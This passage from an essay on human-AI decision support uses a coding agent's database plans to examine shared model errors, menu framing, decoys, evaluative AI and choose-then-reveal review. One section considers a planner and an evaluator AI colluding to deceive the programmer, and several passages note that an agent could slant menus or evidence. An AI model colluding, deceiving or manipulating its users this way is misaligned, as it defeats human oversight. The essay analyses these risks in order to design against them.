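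The problem may be growing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable. They also found that AI judges score models similar to themselves too generously. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, by 51% to 41%. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

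Models also tend to share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at between 0.1 and 0.3. But models don't share their errors in every task. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined unusual translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by four models. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model made one. The study didn't check ordinary-looking translations, so it may have missed some shared errors. A company can measure the overlap for its own work by giving the planner and the evaluator fifty old migrations whose outcomes it knows.

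### Whether the two systems could collude

Besides sharing errors by accident, a planner and an evaluator might deliberately deceive the programmer if training had given both of them aims that a harmful plan would serve. Drexler has argued elsewhere that collusion between diverse, independent systems is fragile, even if they are far more intelligent than people. A deception can succeed only if every system that could expose it takes part, because one honest report can end it. Agreeing on the same deception becomes harder with more systems and greater differences in their training, tasks and information. Developers can also keep the evaluator from remembering past cases or communicating with the planner except through the plans.

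Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this kind of scheme in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that setting AI systems against one another stops working once they can reason about each other's code, because each could then work out, without communicating, that the other would cooperate. Other critics think dividing the work doesn't remove the danger, because a system that understands enough to design a powerful plan poses the whole safety problem by itself, and a much weaker evaluator couldn't follow the plan well enough to check it. Drexler replies that his argument doesn't require a weak evaluator.

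How much a separate evaluator helps depends largely on how different it is from the planner. Two copies of one model could collude with almost no negotiation, since each can predict the other's behavior from its own. The measured correlations show that models from different companies can also be less independent than they look, although failing on the same questions is very different from sharing a hidden aim. For choosing a database plan, shared errors are probably a larger risk than collusion, because they need no intent and are already common. Collusion matters more where a planner could gain by deceiving people, and there a company has good reason to keep at least one human check that doesn't depend on either system.

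### Two recommendations on one screen

If the tool shows both the planner's choice and the independent evaluator's, the programmer sees two different recommendations in 34% of cases. Suppose the planner picks A and the evaluator picks B. A and B then each have a 47% chance of being best, and C has a 6% chance. If the programmer had also chosen A herself, A's chance rises to 73%. With a single mark, an ideal reasoner's own analysis never changed her final choice. When both choices are shown, it settles most of the disagreements, and she is right about 86% of the time instead of 80%. That falls to 83% if the evaluator repeats 60% of the planner's errors.

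In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin gave people an AI recommendation and a second opinion from another person or another AI. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. When people could choose whether to ask a peer for a second opinion, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. This favours showing the evaluator's verdict only when the user presses a button, rather than always displaying it as a second label, at least for choices where a mistake would do little harm. The button is less suitable when a mistake would do serious harm, because a programmer who is confidently wrong may never press it.

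A disagreement is more useful if she can see what it is about. Researchers have studied this by comparing *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer, with *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge questions about a text they hadn't read, while human experts who had read it made the arguments. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But the consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, far more often than the planner in the running example is wrong.

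In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to the planner's situation by letting the AI adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges were weaker language models, and wrong answers convinced them less often in debate than in consultancy. A coding agent that marks a plan and writes a paragraph in its favour is acting as a consultant. For the database, the evaluator could write the best case against the marked plan and for its nearest rival, and the programmer would read both sides before choosing. She would have more to read than a single label, and neither side would mention a problem that both the planner and the evaluator had missed.

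## Whether options can be presented neutrally

A coding agent that marks no preferred plan and lists its plans in random order still decides which plans the programmer sees, how much to write about each, and which criteria to use to compare them. The more these decisions influence her choice, the less removing the mark achieves.

### Who sets the menu

Which plans the generator lists is probably the strongest influence that remains. In the sepsis trial, physicians shown a list of poor treatments to consider chose one of them about ten times as often as unaided physicians did.

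*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an extreme form of this power. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that voters like at least as much as the fallback. That budget can be far larger than voters want.

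A coding agent that favours big projects could do the same. Suppose the programmer thinks £20,000 is the right amount to spend, and minds overspending and underspending equally. If she refuses the agent's plan, the company falls back on a £5,000 patch, which is £15,000 below her ideal, so she will accept any plan that costs up to £35,000. In general, if her ideal is *x* and the fallback is *q*, the agent can get her to accept a plan costing up to 2*x* − *q*. Without the patch, the fallback is to spend nothing, and the limit rises to £40,000. The worse her fallback, the more the agent can get her to spend, even if it describes every plan honestly.

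A longer menu doesn't solve this if the agent writes all of it. Given plans at £34,000, £38,000 and £45,000, she picks the cheapest and may feel she has been careful with money. A single £20,000 plan from another source would end the agent's advantage, so it helps if she can ask for a cheaper plan, write one herself or get proposals from a second generator. This matters even if the agent has no hidden aim, because a habit of proposing large rewrites would produce the same menu.

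### Order, decoys and wording

The best evidence on the effect of order comes from elections. California has used a lottery since 1975 to set the order of candidates for statewide offices. Ho and Imai (2008) found in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* that being listed first helped every kind of candidate in primaries, typically by one to three percentage points for those from major parties. It may have changed the winner in about 9% of the primaries. In general elections, where voters can go by party, it had no significant effect on major-party candidates.

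Order therefore seems to matter most to people who have little other information, and it usually influences choices less than advice does. The single recommendation in the sepsis trial raised the share of physicians choosing the recommended treatment by about 19 percentage points, though choosing a treatment is very different from voting.

A *decoy* is an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals and so makes that rival look good. In *Predictably Irrational*, Ariely (2008) describes how he offered 100 students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: online only for $59, print only for $125, or both for $125. Nobody chose print only, and 84 chose both. When he removed the print-only option, only 32 out of 100 chose both. The test was informal, and the effect was unusually large. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports that decoys mostly stopped working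 when people saw pictures or tried the products instead of comparing numbers. But an agent's menu usually consists of words and numbers, where decoys work best.

Wording can change which option people choose even when the facts stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. 72% preferred a programme described as saving 200 people to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 people die. An agent could likewise write that the archive plan keeps this year's orders instantly available, or that it makes older orders slow to open. Length probably matters too, since the AI systems' advantage in the persuasion experiments seemed to come from making more claims.

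The effect of the choice of criteria is harder to spot. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several smaller ones. With the earlier scores, splitting the table beats adding indexes only if durability gets more than about 56% of the weight. Suppose a menu has one row for speed and two for durability, such as "room for growth" and "years until the next redesign". If the programmer weighs the rows equally, durability gets two-thirds of the weight and splitting the table wins. With two rows for speed and one for durability, adding indexes wins, even though both menus could be accurate.

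### Whether any presentation is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein (2008) argue in *Nudge* that neutral design doesn't exist. Their example is a school cafeteria, where the order of the food affects what children eat. The food has to be in some order, so the person who arranges it can't avoid influencing the children. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should try to make the children better off while leaving them free to choose. The same reasoning favours marking a preferred plan, because if the agent will influence the programmer anyway, it might as well point the programmer to the plan it thinks best.

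A designer who can't eliminate the influence of presentation can still choose a format that sways a few people in a hundred over one that sways twenty. It also matters whether the influence consistently favours the plan the system prefers. Suppose 10% of programmers take whatever comes first and the rest divide evenly among three plans. If the agent always lists its preferred plan first, that plan gets 40% of the choices and the others get 30% each. If the agent shuffles the plans, each gets a third, because position still decides 10% of the choices but no longer favours the preferred plan.

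Thaler and Sunstein consider arranging the cafeteria's food in random order and accept that this is neutral in one sense. They object that children in some schools would eat worse through bad luck. The objection is fair for plans too, because shuffling removes the best plan's small advantage whenever the agent would have listed it first. Random order limits the harm from a planner that favors the wrong plans, but it also makes a good planner slightly less helpful.

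Shuffling also corrects only for the order of the plans. The length and tone of their descriptions need to be balanced separately, and shuffling can't restore a plan that the agent left out. A developer can still measure the remaining slant by randomly giving users different descriptions of the same plans. If the share of users who choose a plan changes by two percentage points between versions, the wording hardly matters, but a change of twenty points means the wording is steering users much as marking a preferred option would.

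### Rewriting a slanted menu

Here is a menu for the slow database with no mark but a good deal of slant:

1. **Split the largest table automatically.** Fixes slow searches at the root and leaves room for years of growth. The migration tool moves every record and checks the result.
2. **Split the largest table by hand.** The same design, but takes five weeks and is easier to get wrong.
3. **Add indexes.** A stopgap. Searches may slow down again.

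The second plan is a decoy, since it is worse than the first in every way listed in the menu. The first plan has the longest description and no listed drawbacks, while the third has no listed advantages. The menu also omits the archive plan and the two days that adding indexes would take.

A fairer version drops the decoy, restores the archive plan and covers the same questions for each plan. Software would shuffle the columns for each user. The figures are invented.

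| | Add indexes | Move old records into an archive | Split the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The database keeps extra lookup lists | Orders over a year old move to separate storage | One large table becomes several smaller ones |
| Work needed | 2 days | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Site offline | Not at all | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Searches stay fast for | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 years | 5 years or more |
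| Time to undo it | Minutes | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Main drawback | Saving an order takes slightly longer | Old orders take about 20 seconds to open | Programmers must rewrite 40 queries |
| Suits a company that | Will replace the system soon | Rarely opens old orders | Needs the system to last |

The agent could add a line below the table, such as "I also considered a faster server but left it out because of its monthly cost." The programmer would then know about one plan the agent rejected and could object to the reason, though she still wouldn't see every possible plan.

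Even this table is slanted, because three rows measure the effort and disruption of the change and only one measures how long the repair lasts. A programmer who counts which plan wins the most rows will choose indexes. The agent could merge the three rows, but that would hide the difference between a long project and a long outage. Letting her pick the criteria before she sees any plans would be better.

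Using the same template for every plan can also create a false balance. If one plan is worse than another on every row, the table should make that obvious. An agent that searches for a merit in the worse plan to make the two look even is misleading the user.

### Option sets with no favourite

Another design filters out the poor options and presents the rest as equals. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for classification, where each case has one correct label, but tests it only on simulated experts. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a trial with 2,751 people, who identified the subjects of photographs from 16 categories.

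The method is *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to decide how many options to keep:

1. A classifier gives each of the 16 labels a score for how likely it is to be right.
2. The researchers run it on 120 images whose labels they know, and note the score it gives each correct label.
3. They set a cut-off that would have kept the correct label in a chosen share of those cases, such as 95%.
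4. For a new image, the person sees every label whose score passes the cut-off.

If the new images resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right label about 95% of the time. A stricter cut-off gives a shorter list, which makes the choice easier but leaves out the right label more often.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested two versions of a system that lists possible labels. The strict version allowed people to choose only a listed label, while the lenient one also offered "Other". On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Across the useful range of cut-offs, people did better with the strict version than with the lenient one, presumably because those who went outside the list gave up more right answers than they gained.

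This result complicates the case for dropping the mark to let people decide more freely. The set had no favourite, but it worked better when people had to choose from it, which restricts them more than any "(Recommended)" label. The comparison between strict and lenient lists also doesn't show whether a set with no option marked works better than the same set with one marked. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) does offer evidence that people can use such sets effectively, and *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the idea to a series of decisions in a game about saving a forest from wildfire.

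Filtering options with a cut-off is harder for plans than for photograph labels. A photograph has one right label from a fixed list, but a coding agent writes new plans each time, and the company may know the outcomes of only a few dozen past migrations. The cut-off can also leave a single plan, in which case the programmer again sees only an Approve button, which is the strongest way to mark a preferred option.

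### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). This is the approach described earlier of giving evidence on both sides, normally without a recommendation. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. That is weak evidence of what people would use when they are busy, and Miller notes that in other experiments people least liked the designs that made them think harder.

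Miller's main argument is that a recommendation changes what people think about. A doctor who sees an AI diagnosis tends to ask why the system produced it and whether its reasoning is sound, while a doctor without one asks what is causing the symptoms. He thinks good decision-makers approach the question of cause by forming a few hypotheses, looking for evidence on each and revising their views. An explained recommendation interrupts this process because it supplies reasons for one answer and against the rest.

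His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool then lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and the evidence against it (its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change). She can then examine another diagnosis or compare any two. A coding agent could likewise show the points for and against the archive plan when the programmer clicks on it, and let her choose which plan to examine next.

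Miller supports this with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation can also provide an early conclusion to test, as it may have done for the sepsis physicians, so the study supports a neutral menu less than it seems to. Miller wants the conclusion to come from the human, who may be more willing to criticise her own idea than one from an apparently authoritative system.

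Tim Miller's evaluative AI presents evidence for and against options instead of recommending one. He suggests using it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at large scale, and that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. By his own criteria, evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those it affects. The tool also still controls which options people see, as when it narrows seven diagnoses to three.

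### Four tests of the idea

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had people put houses into a low, medium or high price band. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate the chance that a stranger earned more than the median income. Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues, in *Keep talking and nobody decides*, had people check social media posts for misinformation with help from a chatbot. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had people judge whether a given theme connected some of the 16 words in a puzzle.

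The first two studies used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. The two rows of scores aren't comparable.

| Task | People in the study | With a recommendation | Without one | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 302 | Score of 0.29 | Score of 0.27 | Yes |
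| Incomes | 375 | Score of 0.173 | Score of 0.230 | No |
| Misinformation | 99 | 82% right | 76% right | Yes |
| Word puzzles | 290 | Similar accuracy | Similar accuracy | No |

The house-price result depends heavily on the AI having been wrong half the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its recommendation chose its answer 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw the evidence for and against all three bands. When it was right, people rejected its answer 18% of the time with the recommendation and 24% without it. If these rates held for a better AI, hiding the recommendation would produce fewer right answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided a wrong recommendation found the right answer. By this estimate, the 80% accurate plan generator in the running example should show its recommendation, at least if nobody will use the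 programmer's disagreements to find its errors.

Evidence can also mislead people when no option is recommended. In a follow-up by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the medium band, and everyone in the evaluative group chose it, but the correct answer was high. A plan generator that writes all the pros and cons could deliberately mislead people in the same way.

Of Kornowicz's five groups, the evaluative group, who had to press buttons to see the evidence, had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence in every round, and most people who looked at both sides opened them within seconds of each other. A group shown the same evidence automatically scored 0.185, compared with 0.200 for people who had no help. The buttons may have been part of the problem. *Enhancing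 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) put the evidence inside the task screen, and found that people who used it relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions. The paper attributes some of that use to easy access, but people who choose to open evidence may already be more careful.

The misinformation study is a looser test of Miller's proposal. It compared two versions of a chatbot that ran on the same model and differed only in their opening message. One began by stating whether the post contained misinformation and how sure it was. The other began by stating that there were many opinions about the post and offering to help. People sent slightly more messages to the second version (1.29 per post against 1.14) but made more mistakes with it. Each person judged five posts with each version, so the six-point gap amounts to about one extra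 mistake for every three people. Mortaga and colleagues don't state how often the recommendations were right, so it is hard to tell whether people judged better with the first version or copied a reliable chatbot. The second version also left people to find the arguments themselves, whereas Miller's tool would have supplied them.

#### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Benk and Miller examined the kinds of mistakes people made as well as their accuracy. Two programmers who each review 50 sound plans and 50 flawed ones could both be right 80 times out of 100 but make different mistakes. One might reject 15 sound plans and approve 5 flawed ones, while the other rejects 5 sound plans and approves 15 flawed ones. A company would much rather have the first programmer review changes to its customer records.

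*Signal detection theory* separately measures how well a person distinguishes real themes from false ones and how much evidence she needs before answering yes. The second quantity is the *criterion*, *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes she accepts, *F* is the share of false themes she accepts, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *c* means she needs more evidence.

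The simulated AI in the word puzzles was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a bare recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also got an explanation had one 0.34 lower. The criterion was still 0.21 lower for people who could explore alternatives alongside the recommendation. The group who explored the evidence with no recommendation didn't differ significantly from people working alone, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation.

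A lower criterion isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. People without AI were very cautious, with a *c* of about 1.16, where zero would mean no leaning towards yes or no. The recommendations moved *c* closer to zero. If approving a flawed plan is much worse than rejecting a sound one, the shift is a reason to leave out the mark, but otherwise it might be an improvement.

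People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is only weak evidence about how experienced programmers would behave.

### Signals that a decision matters

An AI system can also signal that a decision deserves care without recommending a choice. *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares these *attention signals* with *action signals*, which tell people what to do. The study included about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles. At certain critical moments in a game, the software either revealed the best move or only flagged the moment as important. In other games, players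 had no help.

Action signals and attention signals both improved play compared with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the later moves as well. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from an attention signal alone, while weaker players gained less and often needed to see the move.

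Poulidis and colleagues think the revealed move interrupted the players' thinking and left them unprepared for what came next. The move itself may also have been part of the problem. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a strong chess program's top move is best only if the player follows it up correctly. A weaker player may do better with a simpler move. A plan generator can make the same mistake by marking a database design that is excellent for experts but that the programmer's team can't maintain.

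For the database, an attention signal might read "This change is hard to undo. Check how each plan treats old orders." It names no preferred plan, but it favours a criterion, and mentioning old orders counts against the archive. The first sentence alone would steer her less, provided it was true of all three plans. It isn't true of all the plans in the balanced table, because removing an index takes minutes, so the agent would have to write "Some of these changes are hard to undo" and let her read along the row to see which ones.

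## Showing the ranking only after the human has chosen

A coding agent can show its ranking only after the programmer has compared the plans and picked one. This procedure, *choose-then-reveal*, is meant to get her independent judgment while still using the agent's assessment. It takes her longer than a marked list, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens when she and the agent disagree.

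### How it works

For the slow database, the procedure could run like this:

1. The agent writes the plans and ranks them. The software saves the ranking before the programmer sees anything.
2. She sees the plans in random order, with no mark.
3. She records a choice, a sentence explaining it, and how sure she is.
4. The software shows her the ranking and the agent's main reason for it.
5. She keeps her choice or changes it, and the software stores both versions.
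6. If her first choice wasn't the top-ranked plan, the software logs the disagreement and sends it to a reviewer, such as a senior colleague.

The software saves the agent's ranking before the user chooses a plan, because an agent that had seen her choice might agree with it. The user also has to write a reason for her choice before she sees the ranking. This makes it harder to click on any plan just to get to the ranking, and it gives the reviewer something to check. If she writes that the company will replace the system next year, the reviewer can see that she and the agent had different goals.

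The last step uses her first choice because her final choice is no longer independent of the agent's ranking. Suppose she gives way to the agent in half of their 48 disagreements per hundred choices, and can't tell when it is right. If the reviewer saw only the remaining disagreements, he would examine 24 cases instead of 48. But the agent is wrong in a third of the cases where she gave way, so 8 wrong plans would go ahead without review.

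Other fields have similar arrangements. In *double reading*, two radiologists examine the same images separately, and a third may settle any disagreement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) mentions child welfare hotlines where staff need a supervisor's approval to screen out a call about a high-risk child.

### The running example with a reviewer

The programmer's first pick matches the generator's in 52 of 100 choices, and the plan they agree on is best 92% of the time. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time settles the other 48, overall accuracy is 0.52 × 0.92 + 0.48 × 0.90, or 91%. That is higher than the accuracy of the programmer (60%), the generator (80%) or the reviewer (90%) alone.

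Part of the gain comes from having a good reviewer. If the company sent him 48 cases at random and used the generator's plan for the rest, accuracy would be 85%. The programmer's judgment adds the other six points by directing the reviewer to cases where the generator is more likely to be wrong.

The result depends on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens when some of them fail.

| Situation | Reviews per 100 choices | Final accuracy |
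|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 48 | 91% |
| The reviewer is right only 80% of the time | 48 | 86% |
| Whenever she and the generator are both wrong, they pick the same plan | 44 | 88% |
| She picks at random | 67 | 87% |
| In half of the cases, she copies the generator's pick by guessing it | 24 | 86% |
| Nobody reviews, and she always takes the top-ranked plan | 0 | 80% |

The weakest assumption is probably that the reviewer is right 90% of the time. Disagreements tend to be harder than ordinary cases, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy overall may do worse on them. He needs to be right in more than 67% of disagreements to do better than always taking the generator's plan.

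The procedure also takes a lot of time. If comparing three plans takes three hours, as assumed earlier, the programmer spends 300 hours on a hundred choices and the reviewer spends 144. The reviewer could make all hundred choices himself in 300 hours and be right 90% of the time. Choose-then-reveal therefore cuts his work by about half with no loss of accuracy, but raises the total from 300 hours to 444. It makes most sense if his time is scarce, or if the programmer would read the plans anyway because she has to carry one out.

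### Whether it helps to let the human go first

Most studies of whether to show AI output before or after people choose have used tasks other than reviewing plans. Fogliato and colleagues worked with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system estimated the chance of each finding and flagged any at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw these assessments with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

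| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images where they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, so the correct answer is fairly certain. Radiologists who answered first did somewhat better when the AI was wrong and somewhat worse when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the others. Overall accuracy is a blunt measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

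Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately also asked for second opinions more often when they disagreed with it. When they identified a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's view 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who answered before seeing its output. People who have already committed to an answer may see less reason to consult anyone, though the numbers are small and uncertain. So the software, not the programmer, should decide which disagreements go to the reviewer.

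*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used designs meant to make them think, which required them to answer first, press a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

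When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three other designs combined. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with those designs, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, the three designs scored 57% and the immediate suggestion 56%. Because the three designs did much better when the AI was wrong, the similar overall scores imply that they did about five points worse when it was right. The experiment did not show that choosing first worked better than the button or the wait.

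Neither of these older studies used a language model, but a more recent trial did. *From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with a clinician's and commented on where they agreed and differed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinicians went first, and 75% with conventional resources. The preprint reports that the difference between the two orders could be chance (p = 0.22).

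The order did change how the AI behaved. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a later analysis of 58 cases. When the clinician went first, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had been told to reason independently, but it had seen the clinician's answer. A coding agent that saw the programmer's choice first could be influenced in the same way.

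These experiments give little reason to expect that changing the order alone will improve decisions. Letting the human go first seems to replace some mistakes with others. None of the experiments involved sending disagreements to a reviewer, though, and that step produces the improvement over the generator in the running example.

### How it can fail

The simplest problem is that people stick to their first answers. In the X-ray study, radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. If the programmer revised her answers that rarely and nobody reviewed her choices, her accuracy would rise from 60% to 61%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished decision takes mental effort, and that people dislike abandoning work they have already done. They also cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people felt more regret when they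 had reversed a decision, even if the reversal improved the result.

However, people don't always stick to their first choice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people answered personal finance questions before seeing advice from an AI. Among those who got advice every time, self-rated experts switched to the AI's option 38% of the time and everyone else switched 73% of the time. The form of the advice may explain much of why they switched more often than the radiologists. The finance AI wrote an argument for one option, while the X-ray tool showed a probability beside each of 33 findings. A coding agent that explains its top plan is closer to the finance AI, so programmers may switch to its choice more often than the radiologists switched to their tool's, including when the agent is wrong.

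Another danger is a token choice. A programmer who knows that the ranking is one click away can pick any plan and type "looks best". Random picks don't help the reviewer find the generator's errors, and they can be hard to spot. About three-quarters of the probability estimates in the X-ray study stayed at the default of 0%, and Fogliato and colleagues couldn't tell whether the radiologists were certain or just hadn't bothered to change them. The company can check for token choices of plans by comparing first choices with how the migrations turn out. A programmer whose first choices are right only a third of the time is either guessing or lacks the skill to judge the plans.

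Users may also dislike the procedure enough to abandon it. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 from the others, although both groups took about the same time. In the meal experiment, people tended to give lower ratings to the designs they did better with when the AI was wrong. On the full task of choosing an ingredient and its replacement, the designs significantly improved performance on wrong suggestions only among people who generally enjoy hard thinking.

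The programmer can also learn to predict the ranking. After fifty reveals, she may know that the agent usually prefers to split tables. If disagreeing means writing to a reviewer and waiting a day, she has a good reason to pick what she expects the agent to pick. If she does this successfully in half of the cases, her choices flag only 8 of the generator's 20 errors instead of 16. The log would nevertheless look better, because agreement would rise from 52% to 76%.

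A company can reduce this risk by revealing the ranking in only some cases and silently comparing the choices in the rest. The reviewer can still examine every disagreement, so the calculation above stays the same. But the programmer has fewer chances to correct her own slips, and she learns less from the agent when it is right.

### The ranking on request

A lighter version hides the ranking behind a button that the programmer can press without first recording a choice. She might press it after reading all three plans or before reading any, so a log of her final choices is weak evidence of her independent judgment.

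People don't necessarily press such a button when it would help them most. *Is it auto or manual?*, a conference abstract, describes two experiments in which people judged the motion of dots on a screen and could ask an aid for its recommendation. On their own, they were right about 95% of the time on easier trials and 55% on harder ones. When the aid's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, they consulted it more often on the easier trials, where they were much more accurate than it was. A good reputation may therefore lead a programmer to consult the agent about things she understands better than it does.

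In the other experiment, the recommendation loaded automatically after a delay. With a shorter delay, people more often looked at the recommendation and then disagreed with it. Some people quickly agreed with the recommendation, while others took the time to combine it with what they saw. Some programmers could therefore use the same button to get a second opinion, while others use it as a shortcut.

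### Working out when to show it

A designer can work out in which cases the ranking helps, rather than leaving the timing to the user. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The method determines when an AI system should decide alone, when it should show its assessment to a person, and when the person should decide without it.

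The method uses a curve, *V(x)*. The AI gives a well-calibrated probability that each statement is true, and *V(x)* is the share of statements given probability *x* that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. The curve includes the effects of people's knowledge, biases and laziness, so the designer doesn't need a theory of how they think.

An AI that decides alone is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false", so its accuracy is max{*x*, 1 − *x*} when it picks the likelier answer. The designer compares this with *V(x)*. On the curve that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, people who saw a probability of 57% were right 64% of the time, so a person should decide those cases. People who saw 81% were right 79% of the time, so the AI would do slightly better alone. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI, so automation raises accuracy only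 because people sometimes override the AI when they shouldn't.

The shape of the curve determines whether people should see the exact figure. Suppose half of the cases have a probability of 50% and half have 90%. If people see these figures, their accuracy is the average of *V*(0.5) and *V*(0.9). If the system reports 70% for every case, their accuracy is *V*(0.7). When the curve is *convex*, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl, the average is at least as high as *V*(0.7), so the system should show the exact figure.

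If people stop making an effort when the AI is confident, hiding some information can improve their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which people were more accurate with a less precise AI for this reason.

To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people each check 30 statements with probabilities from GPT-4o. The curve was roughly convex, and people did worse than the AI alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The researchers then tested five arrangements on another 2,000 people. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

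| Who decides when the AI is confident | Who decides when it is uncertain | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | No assessment | 68.9% |
| People | People | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI | People | No assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI | People | The exact probability | 74.9% |

If people have to make every decision, these results support showing them the AI's assessment, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its assessment in the others made no detectable difference. People ignored good advice mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

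Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a system combining people's reported probabilities with the AI's in the best possible way could reach 75.3% accuracy, barely above the best arrangement in the table. That small gain doesn't show what an independent first choice would add, because participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their own. The researchers deliberately left out systems that ask the human first, partly because people might exaggerate their reports to influence the result.

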